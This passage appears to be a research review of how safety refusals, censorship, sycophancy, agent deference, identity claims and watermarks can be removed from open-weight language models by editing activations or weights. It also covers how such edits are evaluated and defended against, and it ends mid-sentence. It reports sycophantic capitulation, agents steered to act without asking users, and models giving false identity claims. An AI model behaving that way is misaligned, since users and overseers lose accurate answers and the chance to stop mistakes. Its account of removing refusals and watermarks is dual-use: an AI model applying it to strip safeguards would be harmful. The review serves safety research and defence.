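Safety training and political censorship both train a model to withhold what its developer doesn't want it to output. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) uses "censorship" for both, because people with different values will disagree about which restrictions deserve the name. Cyberey and Evans found a direction from compliance to refusal in the activations of eight open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Setting the activations to neutral along this direction left the models refusing harmful requests about half the time. Pushing the activations further towards compliance brought the probability of refusal below 10 per cent in most of the models.

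Cyberey and Evans then studied reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On some sensitive topics, these models skipped the reasoning they normally write before answering. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and report that pushing activations away from the direction associated with it removes the censorship. Missing reasoning is easy to recognise, so it is easy to sort the texts used to compute the direction.

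At least part of this censorship is in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors and found that distilled models inherit the behaviour, though imperfectly, and that a simple jailbreak prompt gets round most of it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets findings of this kind as a sign that the censorship comes from training and not only from a filter on the company's API. Editing a model cannot remove a filter on the company's server, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights avoids that filter anyway.

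Removing refusals removes only one form of censorship. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They distinguish hard censorship, where the model refuses or gives a canned reply, from soft censorship, where it answers but omits or plays down something important. The two rarely occurred together. An edit could remove every refusal but leave the omissions, and the model would then seem to have become candid to anyone who only counted refusals.

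*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) comes closer to the soft form. The researchers identified a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that they associate with the Chinese government's positions, and designed a test that varies each feature's strength. The test scores answers for agreement with the government as well as for censorship, which measures candour better than counting refusals does.

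### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to the user at the expense of accuracy, resembles a gate if the model has the right answer but doesn't give it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, cite research suggesting that the model represents the correct answer internally and then overrides it. Researchers disagree about whether there is a direction to remove.

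*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports the most favourable result. It found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without disturbing the other two. If that holds generally, a developer could make a model less sycophantic without making it contrary.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found, by contrast, that the direction captured agreement in general. The model agreed sycophantically in 93 per cent of cases when the prompt was casual, but in only 5 per cent when it was neutral. The edit reduced the model's agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 3 per cent under the casual prompt and by 30 per cent under the neutral one, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove.

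Aamir and Bin Adil studied a narrower behaviour, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They put trivia questions to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, then challenged each answer with a scripted objection. The Qwen model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases, and the Llama model did so in 43.1 per cent. They then looked for a direction that could predict, just before the second answer, whether the model would give in.

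They measured success as the probability that a case in which the model gave in scores higher along the direction than one in which it held firm. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a pilot with Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the same conversations they had used to compute it. On questions not used to compute the direction, the best scores in the full experiment were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the minimum of 0.70 they had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one, so it can find a direction when there is one.

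The high pilot score was an artefact, because with 52 conversations and 1,536 numbers per activation, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even randomly labelled ones. Claims about directions deserve little trust if they were tested only on the examples used to find the directions. But the negative result covers only two very small models and one point in the computation. The researchers also never tried an edit, because they had planned one only if the direction passed the test. They mention a study in which researchers could steer sycophancy through a small set of attention heads but not through directions like theirs.

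### Deference to the user in agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. An agent that asks its user before acting gives the user a chance to stop a mistake. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tested whether changing activations could alter this behaviour in a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. Yap built vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference), and the study covered 1,800 runs on 50 tasks.

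Without a vector, 78 per cent of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user, and none ran code. With the autonomy vector added, 5 per cent were questions and 48 per cent ran code. The other four vectors also reduced the number of questions, including the deference vector. Its examples included following instructions literally, which perhaps left the agent less to ask about. Yap concludes that the five traits share a single axis from deferring to the user to acting independently.

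The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.09. Most came from different layers, which makes the angles hard to compare, but the two from the same layer, for tool use and risk, had a cosine of only −0.065. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore still change the same behaviour, as one would expect from Young's review. This weakens any argument that an edit is safe because its direction is perpendicular to refusal, including the one based on Dadfar's direction for self-examination.

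The evidence for a single axis is weaker than the study's headline result suggests. The study counted a run as autonomous if the agent never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing. With the risk vector, the agent made no tool calls in 70 per cent of runs, up from 38 per cent, and the persistence vector also mainly suppressed activity. These two vectors' high autonomy scores may therefore partly reflect inactivity. The case for a shared axis rests mainly on the vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference, which made the agent use tools more.

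The experiment also used only one model, and it added vectors instead of removing a direction. Even so, anyone who relies on an open-weight agent to ask before it acts should not assume that it will still do so when someone else runs it. Yap warns that the same vectors could make an agent more useful for legitimate work and also bypass deference that matters for safety.

### Claims of identity and watermarks

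Developers also train models to state who made them. In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed such claims by locating the components that produced them and setting their output to zero, rather than subtracting a direction. The claim often returned by another route. When Qwen3.5-4B stopped naming itself as Qwen, it named Alibaba instead, and the researchers had to disable more components. They then re-enabled any components that did not need to stay off.

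Researchers targeted a model's claims about its identity, the date its training data ends, and the amount of text it can process. The claims disappeared in all nine runs, which covered Qwen and two configurations of GLM-4.7-Flash. In most runs the model lost little or no general ability. The tests were small, though, with two to ten questions to guide each removal and three more to check it.

The behaviour targeted for removal in GLM was a false claim about its identity. The model usually gave its real name when asked plainly, but some questions reliably led it to claim that it was Claude or Llama. A model's statements about its maker are therefore weak evidence of its origin, whether or not someone has edited the model.

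The watermark in this study is a hidden behaviour that lets an owner recognise a copy of a model. The researchers trained Qwen to judge two different strings of text equal whenever a secret phrase appeared, then removed the behaviour, in the end by disabling one component. When they planted the same watermark in three separate places, removing it at first meant disabling 315 components, which cut the model's score on a general test from 9 out of 10 to 5. Switching some of them back on raised the score to 8. The researchers tested their own watermark on a local copy, so the result does not show that any commercial watermark would fail.

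Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure for removing an unwanted identity claim could also remove a safety behaviour. They used it to remove refusals to write adult fiction, and it succeeded in all three configurations. However, on a test of following precise instructions, Qwen's score fell by 23 percentage points, and GLM's fell by 17 when it answered without reasoning first. Subtracting a refusal direction did not change the benchmark scores but left one or two refusals in place in both of these cases. The researchers deliberately did not try to remove refusals to help with dangerous capabilities, so the warning about those is an inference from a milder case.

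### How far the results generalise

The table sets out the main results and how much weight each can bear.

| Behaviour | Models | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 13 chat models (Arditi and colleagues); 8 models, some of them the same (Cyberey and Evans) | Edits suppress most refusals | Strong; several groups agree |
| Refusals of 11 kinds together | Gemma, Llama and Qwen, 7–9 billion parameters (Joad and colleagues) | One mixed direction turns 70–87% into answers | Moderate; one study |
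| Refusal on instruction | Llama, 8 billion; Qwen, 3 billion (Wang and colleagues) | Five directions do not give reliable control | Limited; two small models |
| Political censorship | Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Cyberey and Evans) | Steering restores reasoning and answers | Limited; tests refusals better than omissions |
| Sycophantic agreement | Separate experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* and *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | Separable in one, tied to all agreement in the other | Conflicting |
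| Giving in to objections | Qwen, 1.5 billion; Llama, 1 billion (Aamir and Bin Adil) | No usable direction found; no edit tried | Careful but narrow |
| Deference in agents | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion (Yap) | Agent acts without asking | Limited; one model, overlapping measures |
| Claims of identity and similar facts | Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash (Jin and colleagues) | Removed in nine of nine runs | Moderate; few test questions |
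| Planted watermark | Qwen3.5-4B (Jin and colleagues) | Removed, at a higher cost when dispersed | Limited; not a deployed watermark |

Editing is less dependable than a list of published successes makes it look. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranging from personality traits to political attitudes. They computed a vector for each, added it, and checked whether the intended answer to a multiple-choice question became more likely. On average it did, but for about a third of the questions the vector made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

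Two geometric properties predicted which behaviours would respond to steering. One is whether the example pairs give differences in similar directions. Each pair has one example with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average of the differences between their activations. If two pairs give differences of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.95 with both. If they give (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with both. Adding this second average moves the activation in a direction far from either difference.

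The other property is how well the two groups of examples separate along the vector. The usual measure, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. For two bell-shaped groups with equal spread, a dividing line halfway between them misplaces about 2 per cent of cases when d′ is 4 and about 31 per cent when it is 1. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with well-separated groups responded more strongly and less often shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended. They are unsure whether this also holds for edits that use a projection, such as removing a refusal direction.

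Good separation of a behaviour in the activations does not guarantee that steering will work either. In the agent study, the activations predicted the risk trait as well as they predicted eagerness to use tools (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.795 and 0.792). Yet the tool-use vector redirected the agent, while the risk vector only made it less active. A direction can accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it, so researchers have to intervene on the direction to find out whether it does.

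A failure to remove a behaviour may also reflect the method more than the model. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the unreliability to using a single straight direction for behaviours that models often represent in more complicated ways. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) found their directions with a non-linear method and combined them across layers, and they report steering some concepts that earlier methods based on contrasting examples could not. A developer therefore can't treat a behaviour as secure just because one kind of edit has failed to remove it.

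### What makes a behaviour removable

Removing a trained behaviour gives a user something new only if the model already has the ability that the training holds back. Jin and colleagues give a simple example using FLUX.2 klein, an image-generation model. When asked for a nude studio portrait of a fictional adult, the model produced a clothed figure. After an edit to the part that processes the prompt, it produced the nude, so it already had the ability. A second edit then removed that output as well. The example rests on one prompt, but it shows that edits can remove an ability as well as the restriction on it.

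The behaviour must also be separable from others that the user wants to keep. Safety refusals meet this condition rather well, because models can lose them and still score about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Agreement with a mistaken user seems to meet it less well, at least when the direction also carries agreement with correct statements. An edit may still remove the behaviour then, but it also makes the model worse.

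A behaviour is easier to remove when few directions or components carry it. Removing one direction is enough to stop safety refusals, and disabling one component was enough to remove the simple watermark. Removing the dispersed watermark meant disabling 148 components, even after the researchers had switched back on all those they could. Developers might therefore use dispersal as a defence, though the watermark was eventually removed. How separate and how concentrated a behaviour is affects how hard it is to remove, but no edit can make up for an ability the model lacks.

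Knowledge that a model never learned is the clearest case of a missing ability. Subtracting a direction or disabling a component adds no knowledge, and neither does adding a vector, since the vector comes from the model's own activations on other texts. If training never taught a model how to make a particular toxin, removing its refusals will at most produce a fluent guess. A test that counts only whether the model complied will record that guess as a success and overstate the danger. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data depends on this difference between knowledge a model refuses to share and knowledge it lacks.

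The difference matters less for an agent with internet access, which can look up what its weights don't contain. In Yap's study, the vector for tool use raised total tool calls from 67 to 213, and 88 per cent of the calls were web searches.

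## Testing an edit and measuring its side effects

Counting refusals before and after an edit shows only whether the model refuses less. An evaluator also needs to know whether the new answers are useful, whether a different edit would have had the same effect, and what else has changed in the model. This requires comparing the edited model with both the original and a control on several measures.

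### Three versions of one model

The evaluator puts the same questions to the unedited model, the edited model and a control copy edited in the same way but along a random direction. The unedited model provides a baseline. Young's ten unedited models, for example, failed to refuse between 10 and 44 per cent of the harmful prompts, so the edits did not cause all the compliance in the edited versions.

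Removing a random direction as a control tests whether the choice of direction matters. If this changes a behaviour as much as removing the refusal direction does, the result is not evidence that refusal controls that behaviour. A single random direction may be unusual, so the evaluator should try several and check whether the refusal edit's effect falls outside the range of theirs.

Removing a random direction can be too weak a control, since it may look harmless only because it is a smaller edit than removing the refusal direction. In an activation with n numbers, removing a random direction takes away 1/n of the squared length on average, so the part removed is about 1/√n as long as the activation. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 numbers per token, that is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Removing the refusal direction should take away more from a harmful request, because researchers choose that direction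 for how far harmful requests extend along it.

If the edit adds a vector instead, the evaluator can use a random vector of the same size as a control, but that vector may also weaken the model's safeguards. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding a random direction raised harmful compliance from 0 per cent to between 2 and 27 per cent. The abstract on the ICLR website gives 1 to 13 per cent. On either figure, a random control cannot replace the unedited model as a baseline, so the evaluator needs both.

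The table lists what to measure in each version.

| Measurement | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | The edit did what its maker intended | The test reuses the prompts that produced the edit |
| Harmful compliance | The model gives harmful help and does not merely stop refusing | Incoherent text counts as compliance |
| Refusal of harmless requests | The model still tells requests apart | A model that refuses everything looks safe |
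| General ability | The change is not a symptom of a broken model | Short, easy questions miss damage to longer reasoning |
| False claims | New statements are more accurate, not just more frequent | The test has no cases in which the right answer is "no" |

### Scoring the answers

The easiest way to score refusals is to search for stock phrases, but this works worst on edited models. Young tested edited models on 972 harmful prompts not used to make the edits, and compared a phrase search with an automatic judge that classified whole answers. The two methods agreed fairly well on unedited models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). After the edits, kappa fell to 0.39.

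When the search covered only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the search and the judge gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models. For individual models, their rates differed by an average of 7 percentage points, in either direction, so the close averages are little help to someone testing a single model. At least one method is therefore unreliable on edited models, but nobody had checked the judge against human ratings of them, so it is unclear which.

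An answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless. If an edit were so strong that the model responded to 100 harmful prompts by repeating one word, a phrase search would find no refusals and the edit would be scored as a complete success. Young checked for this and found that at most 0.6 per cent of answers were empty, repetitive or unreadable, so incoherence does not explain those results. Even so, a second classifier judged only 75.1 per cent of the non-refusals from the larger edited models to be harmful. About two-thirds of all non-refusals reached the length limit, so the classifiers often scored only the start of an answer and could not assess whether the whole would have worked.

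A single edited copy is also a small sample. When Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and a 14.2-point difference between an older and a newer model disappeared. Results also depend on the choice of prompts. The newer of two Gemma models still refused 4.7 points more of the harmful prompts than the older one, averaged over three ways of removing refusal directions. The difference came entirely from prompts about malicious code, and the newer model refused the other prompts less often.

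### Do models recognise words put in their mouths?

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) shows the value of a random control most clearly. The study used prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A model that would have refused a harmful request will often continue an answer that has already begun. Nguyen and colleagues prefilled answers for ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

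The recognition gap is the percentage of unaided answers that a model claims as intended, minus the percentage of prefilled answers that it claims as intended. A model that always tells the two apart scores 100 points, and one that claims both equally often scores zero. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed an average of 25.3 per cent of the prefilled answers as intended.

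The researchers then removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models. For five of these models, they also made ten control copies, each with a different random direction removed. The table gives the recognition gap in percentage points over all 1,085 prompts.

| Model | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
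| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing refusal reduced the gap in every model, but the random-edit control in the last column supports attributing recognition to refusal only in Gemma-3-27B, where random edits left the gap slightly above its starting level. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, random edits produced 60 to 72 per cent of the reduction that removing refusal did. In Qwen3-14B, they closed the gap just as fully. Removing refusal brought that model's claim rates for prefilled and non-prefilled text to about 74 per cent, while random edits left both above 80 per cent.

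Removing one random direction should barely disturb an activation, so it is odd that the random edits had such large effects. All ten random edits of Qwen3-14B gave a gap between −4.4 and −1.8. Such similar results from unrelated directions suggest that the cause may be something the edits shared, perhaps the procedure for altering and saving the weights. Running a copy of the model through the same procedure without removing a direction would test this.

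General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the lost recognition, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 2.1 points of the original in all six models. But the researchers allowed only a few tokens per answer, enough for a letter, so the test would not detect damage to longer answers.

The gap also probably does not always measure recognition. When the researchers prefilled harmless text on an unrelated subject, the gap in the two Qwen models was within a point of zero, so these models had apparently been objecting to harmful content rather than noticing the insertion. In Gemma-3-27B the gap grew to 34.2 points, which looks more like recognition, although the model could also have disowned the text because the text did not answer the request. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their answer,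 the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, whether or not anyone had.

In the injection experiments on Gemma-3-27B, removing refusal made the model better at reporting a concept that researchers had inserted into its activations. But here the same kind of edit made it worse at denying that inserted words were its own, so an evaluator cannot use one test of self-reports to predict the result of another.

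### Shifts in unrelated judgements

Removing refusals may also change a model's answers to questions that it would never have refused. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock market predictions. Each model played a fund's research director and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the following weeks. All the models saw the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, and each had to state its confidence and write one sentence against its own decision. Short-term share prices are so hard to predict that a consistent difference between two models probably reflects inclination rather than skill.

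The study covered 60 Warsaw-listed companies over 18 weeks, with five answers per company per week, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. The four models were Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and a version of each from which a third party had removed the refusals. The unedited models never refused the task, so Fafuła argues that any difference between the edited and unedited models is a side effect.

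| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against the decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that sentence | −0.95 | −2.17 |

A rising market cannot explain the extra optimism, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market. The edited versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. They were no better at predicting. Fafuła emphasises that confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models, and takes this as evidence against a general loss of inhibition, which should have made both more confident. But Gemma's average confidence fell only very slightly, so this argument is weaker than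 the one based on optimism.

Fafuła's study has no random-direction control, so although the two altered models decide differently from their originals, another edit of similar size might have had the same effect. One third party made both altered models and has not fully published its procedure. The task was in Polish, with one role and one set of instructions, and Fafuła acknowledges that the shift might be towards positive answers in general. The paper is a draft by a single independent researcher.

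Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data. The results confirmed the first, that the edit would increase optimism. The second, that the edit would remove answers with very low confidence, failed because such answers hardly occurred in any model. The third concerned words of doubt, but Fafuła finalised the list of words only after the run, so that result is exploratory.

The paper openly reports two mistakes that are useful to anyone testing a downloaded model. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed by different methods and seemed to show that the edit removed doubt. With uncompressed models, the edited Gemma stated lower confidence than the original. Fafuła later found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions, and reran that whole part of the study with the correct one. A downloaded model can differ from the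 original in more than the edit, so an evaluator should check that both receive exactly the same tokens.

### Lost accuracy in facts, mathematics and code

Recent measurements mostly show a small loss of general ability, with some larger losses. Young gave 42 edited models five tests of knowledge, school mathematics, instruction-following and programming. The average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A small change in the average can include a larger loss on one test, and one edited OLMo model dropped 13.2 points on short programming problems.

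In the worst case, a variant edit of Gemma-4-31B removed more refusals than the edit it was based on, but lowered the model's scores by 21.4 points on average and by 53 on one programming test. A common quick check compares the probabilities that the original and edited models give to the first token of a harmless answer. It would not reliably catch such damage, because across 56 models its results had almost no correlation with lost ability (−0.03). Comparing the probabilities over whole answers gave a stronger correlation (−0.48).

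Mathematics is a more sensitive test than factual recall. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that a small disturbance in one step of a calculation can carry through to the final answer. Models that write out long chains of reasoning have more steps to get wrong. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four such models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning problems, and they generally did worse after the edit. The researchers suggest that the refusal direction partly overlaps with directions that carry general ability, much as in the toy case. They computed the direction from the models' written reasoning rather than the prompt, which may partly explain why they found more damage than earlier studies.

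Knowledge therefore seems to survive the edit fairly well, while long reasoning seems more likely to suffer. Arditi and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores dropped in every model they tested, which suggests that a model can keep its general knowledge and still repeat more falsehoods. An evaluator who tests only with short factual questions is likely to miss both kinds of damage.

### Harmless edits that weaken refusals

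An edit with a harmless purpose can also affect a model's refusals. A company that hosts a model might add a vector to make it more helpful or to make it answer in a fixed format. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of vector on three older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The helpfulness vector came from compliant and refusing replies to 100 harmless instructions. The format vector came from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

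Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and the format vector raised valid JSON output from 69 to 81 per cent. But both also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when an automated jailbreak method repeatedly reworded the request based on the model's replies. Attack success then exceeded 80 per cent, and in some cases approached 99 per cent.

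The compliance vector was meant to reduce refusals, so its effect on harmful requests is less surprising than the JSON vector's. Xiong and colleagues think both vectors make the model less likely to open with a refusal, and that the model then tends to continue as it began. The JSON vector could do this because a JSON answer starts with a bracket rather than an apology. The attackers in these tests could only send text, so a hosting company's edit can weaken safeguards against customers who have no access to the weights.

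Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without a jailbreak prompt, most vectors changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points, but some changed it much more. Adding the self-awareness vector to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the rate from 4 to 42 per cent, and adding a simple jailbreak prompt as well raised it to 80 per cent. This result matters to researchers who want to study a model's statements about itself without weakening its refusals, and it came from many more prompts than the three in Dadfar's more reassuring test.

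Some vectors made the models safer but had side effects. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights reduced harmful answers, but it also made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests. Measuring only harmful answers would have made this vector look like an improvement.

In the five larger models, the angle between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the vector's effect under one type of jailbreak prompt. It did not predict the effect in the smallest model. Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction before adding the vector. This reduced the average effect by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on further directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. The angle is a useful warning, but a company that steers a model still has to retest the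 model's refusals.

### Do side effects deter misuse?

There is only limited evidence that removing refusals damages a model enough to make the edit of little use to people who want to misuse the model. The edit usually lowers ability by a few points at most, and someone who gets a bad copy can make another and keep the best. Young also tested eight altered models published by others. Four of them refused less than any of Young's own edits of the same model, and their average ability was within one point of the original's.

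Side effects also differ in how much they would hinder misuse. If the model has become more optimistic about Polish shares, that is unlikely to matter to someone who wants a fraudulent email. Lower accuracy in long reasoning could hinder a task with many technical steps, but the reasoning tests above used harmless problems, so the same losses may not occur on harmful tasks.

Even if an edited model keeps its general ability, it may not be good at harmful work. Young cites a study in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. One would expect little gain in skill from an edit that adds no knowledge.

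The side effects may fall more heavily on people with no harmful purpose. Someone who downloads an altered model because it refuses fewer harmless questions, and uses it to help make decisions, may get advice that is more optimistic and less tentative. They are unlikely to notice unless they compare its answers with the original model's.

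## Training behaviours that survive an edit

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to train its safeguards to survive tampering. Researchers have proposed many defences, and most did well in their designers' tests. Other groups have since defeated several of them, and have shown that some appear to work only because they leave the model unable to answer sensibly. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, but it can only keep knowledge out and does little to protect a behaviour.

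### Safety training from the start

Safety pre-training changes the text a model first learns from, instead of leaving refusals to post-training. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes refusals harder to remove. They used six versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, which another group had trained on different mixtures of text. The mixtures drew on text that a classifier rated safe, unsafe passages rewritten to be educational or cautionary, tags that marked text as harmful or safe, and dialogues in which an assistant refuses.

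The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after a runtime edit that removed one direction. They used GPT-5 to identify which answers were refusals. Two people also labelled 200 of the answers, and their refusal counts correlated with GPT-5's at about 0.98.

| Training text | Refusals of harmful requests after the edit |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
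| Safe and rewritten text | Fell steeply, from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, with tags | Changed little |
| Safe and rewritten text, with refusal dialogues | Fell less than without the dialogues |
| All four ingredients | Changed least |

The version trained on safe and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before the edit, but the edit removed many of those refusals. The number of refusals before an edit is therefore a poor guide to how many will survive it.

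Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining several safety ingredients in training spreads the safety signal through the model, so that no single direction carries most of it. This is plausible, but they counted refusals and did not measure the spread. They also conclude that refusal dialogues alone are easy to neutralise, though none of the versions they list had only that ingredient. With 50 harmful requests per version, a refusal rate near 80 per cent has a standard error of almost 6 points, so small differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

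The edit may also have been too weak for some models. Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4 and Qwen3-14B all lacked this pre-training, but only the first two lost refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models from the same safety pre-training project with a different kind of tampering. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a series of examples could get past their safeguards.

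Agnihotri and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognise its own refusals, since a developer might use the model to monitor itself, and found that it generally couldn't. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including answers that GPT-5 marked as compliant. When the answers came from edited models, several judges instead missed real refusals, and the disagreement with GPT-5 grew. The judges in the published comparison were unedited models, so even an intact copy is an unreliable monitor of an edited one.

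### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and similar. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction and makes it easy to remove. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a long answer that gave a neutral overview of the subject, refused, and explained why. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary requests and answers to preserve the models' usefulness.

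They then removed the refusal direction from the weights and asked the edited models 550 harmful questions. The last column below gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for the models trained on longer refusals.

| Model | Ordinary model: refusals after the edit | Longer refusals: refusals after the edit | Longer refusals: MMLU before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
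| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The extra training itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The larger losses came only after the edit, so they affect whoever tampers with the model and not ordinary users, which is what a developer would want.

Why the method works is less clear. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In the smallest model, the edit reduced this distance by 38 per cent after ordinary training but only 13 per cent after training on longer refusals. They conclude that the model trained on longer refusals can still distinguish the two kinds of request. But the distance can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model trained on longer refusals ended up with a smaller distance than the ordinary one (61 against 83) and still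 refused more than four times as often.

These results are strong for such a simple method, but they cover only one kind of edit and three small, old models. Because the reason the defence works is unknown, it may fail unpredictably against a different edit.

### Training with the refusal direction suppressed

Another approach is to train the model against simulated attacks. TAR repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general ability. Both assume that an attacker has to fine-tune the model.

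Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) dropped that assumption in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B and then removed refusal directions from the weights without fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered before and after the edit, on three standard sets of requests.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
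|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM barely helped because, as Kuo and colleagues explain, an attacker often doesn't need to teach a pre-trained model anything new, only to remove its refusals.

TAR seems to have held up better, but there are two reasons to doubt this. It lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, so some of its apparent safety may come from the model being less capable. The paper's figures for TAR are also inconsistent. For the same HarmBench test, it reports 33 per cent in one place and 77 per cent in another. On BeaverTails, it reports 26 per cent, but 83 per cent in a separate experiment with the same model.

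Kuo and colleagues then built their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART makes a temporary copy of the model with a refusal direction removed, measures how likely the copy is to produce harmful answers, and adjusts the real weights to make such answers less likely. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART reduced compliance after the edit from 93 to 49 per cent. The model also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none.

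In Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced compliance with harmful requests after the edit from 99 to 65 per cent, but it gave no protection against fine-tuning (76.6 per cent without ART and 76.8 with it). TAR and ART together brought compliance down to 67 per cent after the edit and 43 per cent after fine-tuning. An edited model that answers two-thirds of harmful requests is still useful to someone who wants harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues accept that none of the defences they tested restores the safety of the untouched model.

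### A retest on eight models

The widest comparison so far is in *INSEP*, by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the bank J.P. Morgan. They retested six published defences and one of their own on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four kinds of weight edit, plus prefilling.

They wanted a score that a model could not win by producing harmless gibberish. Their score is

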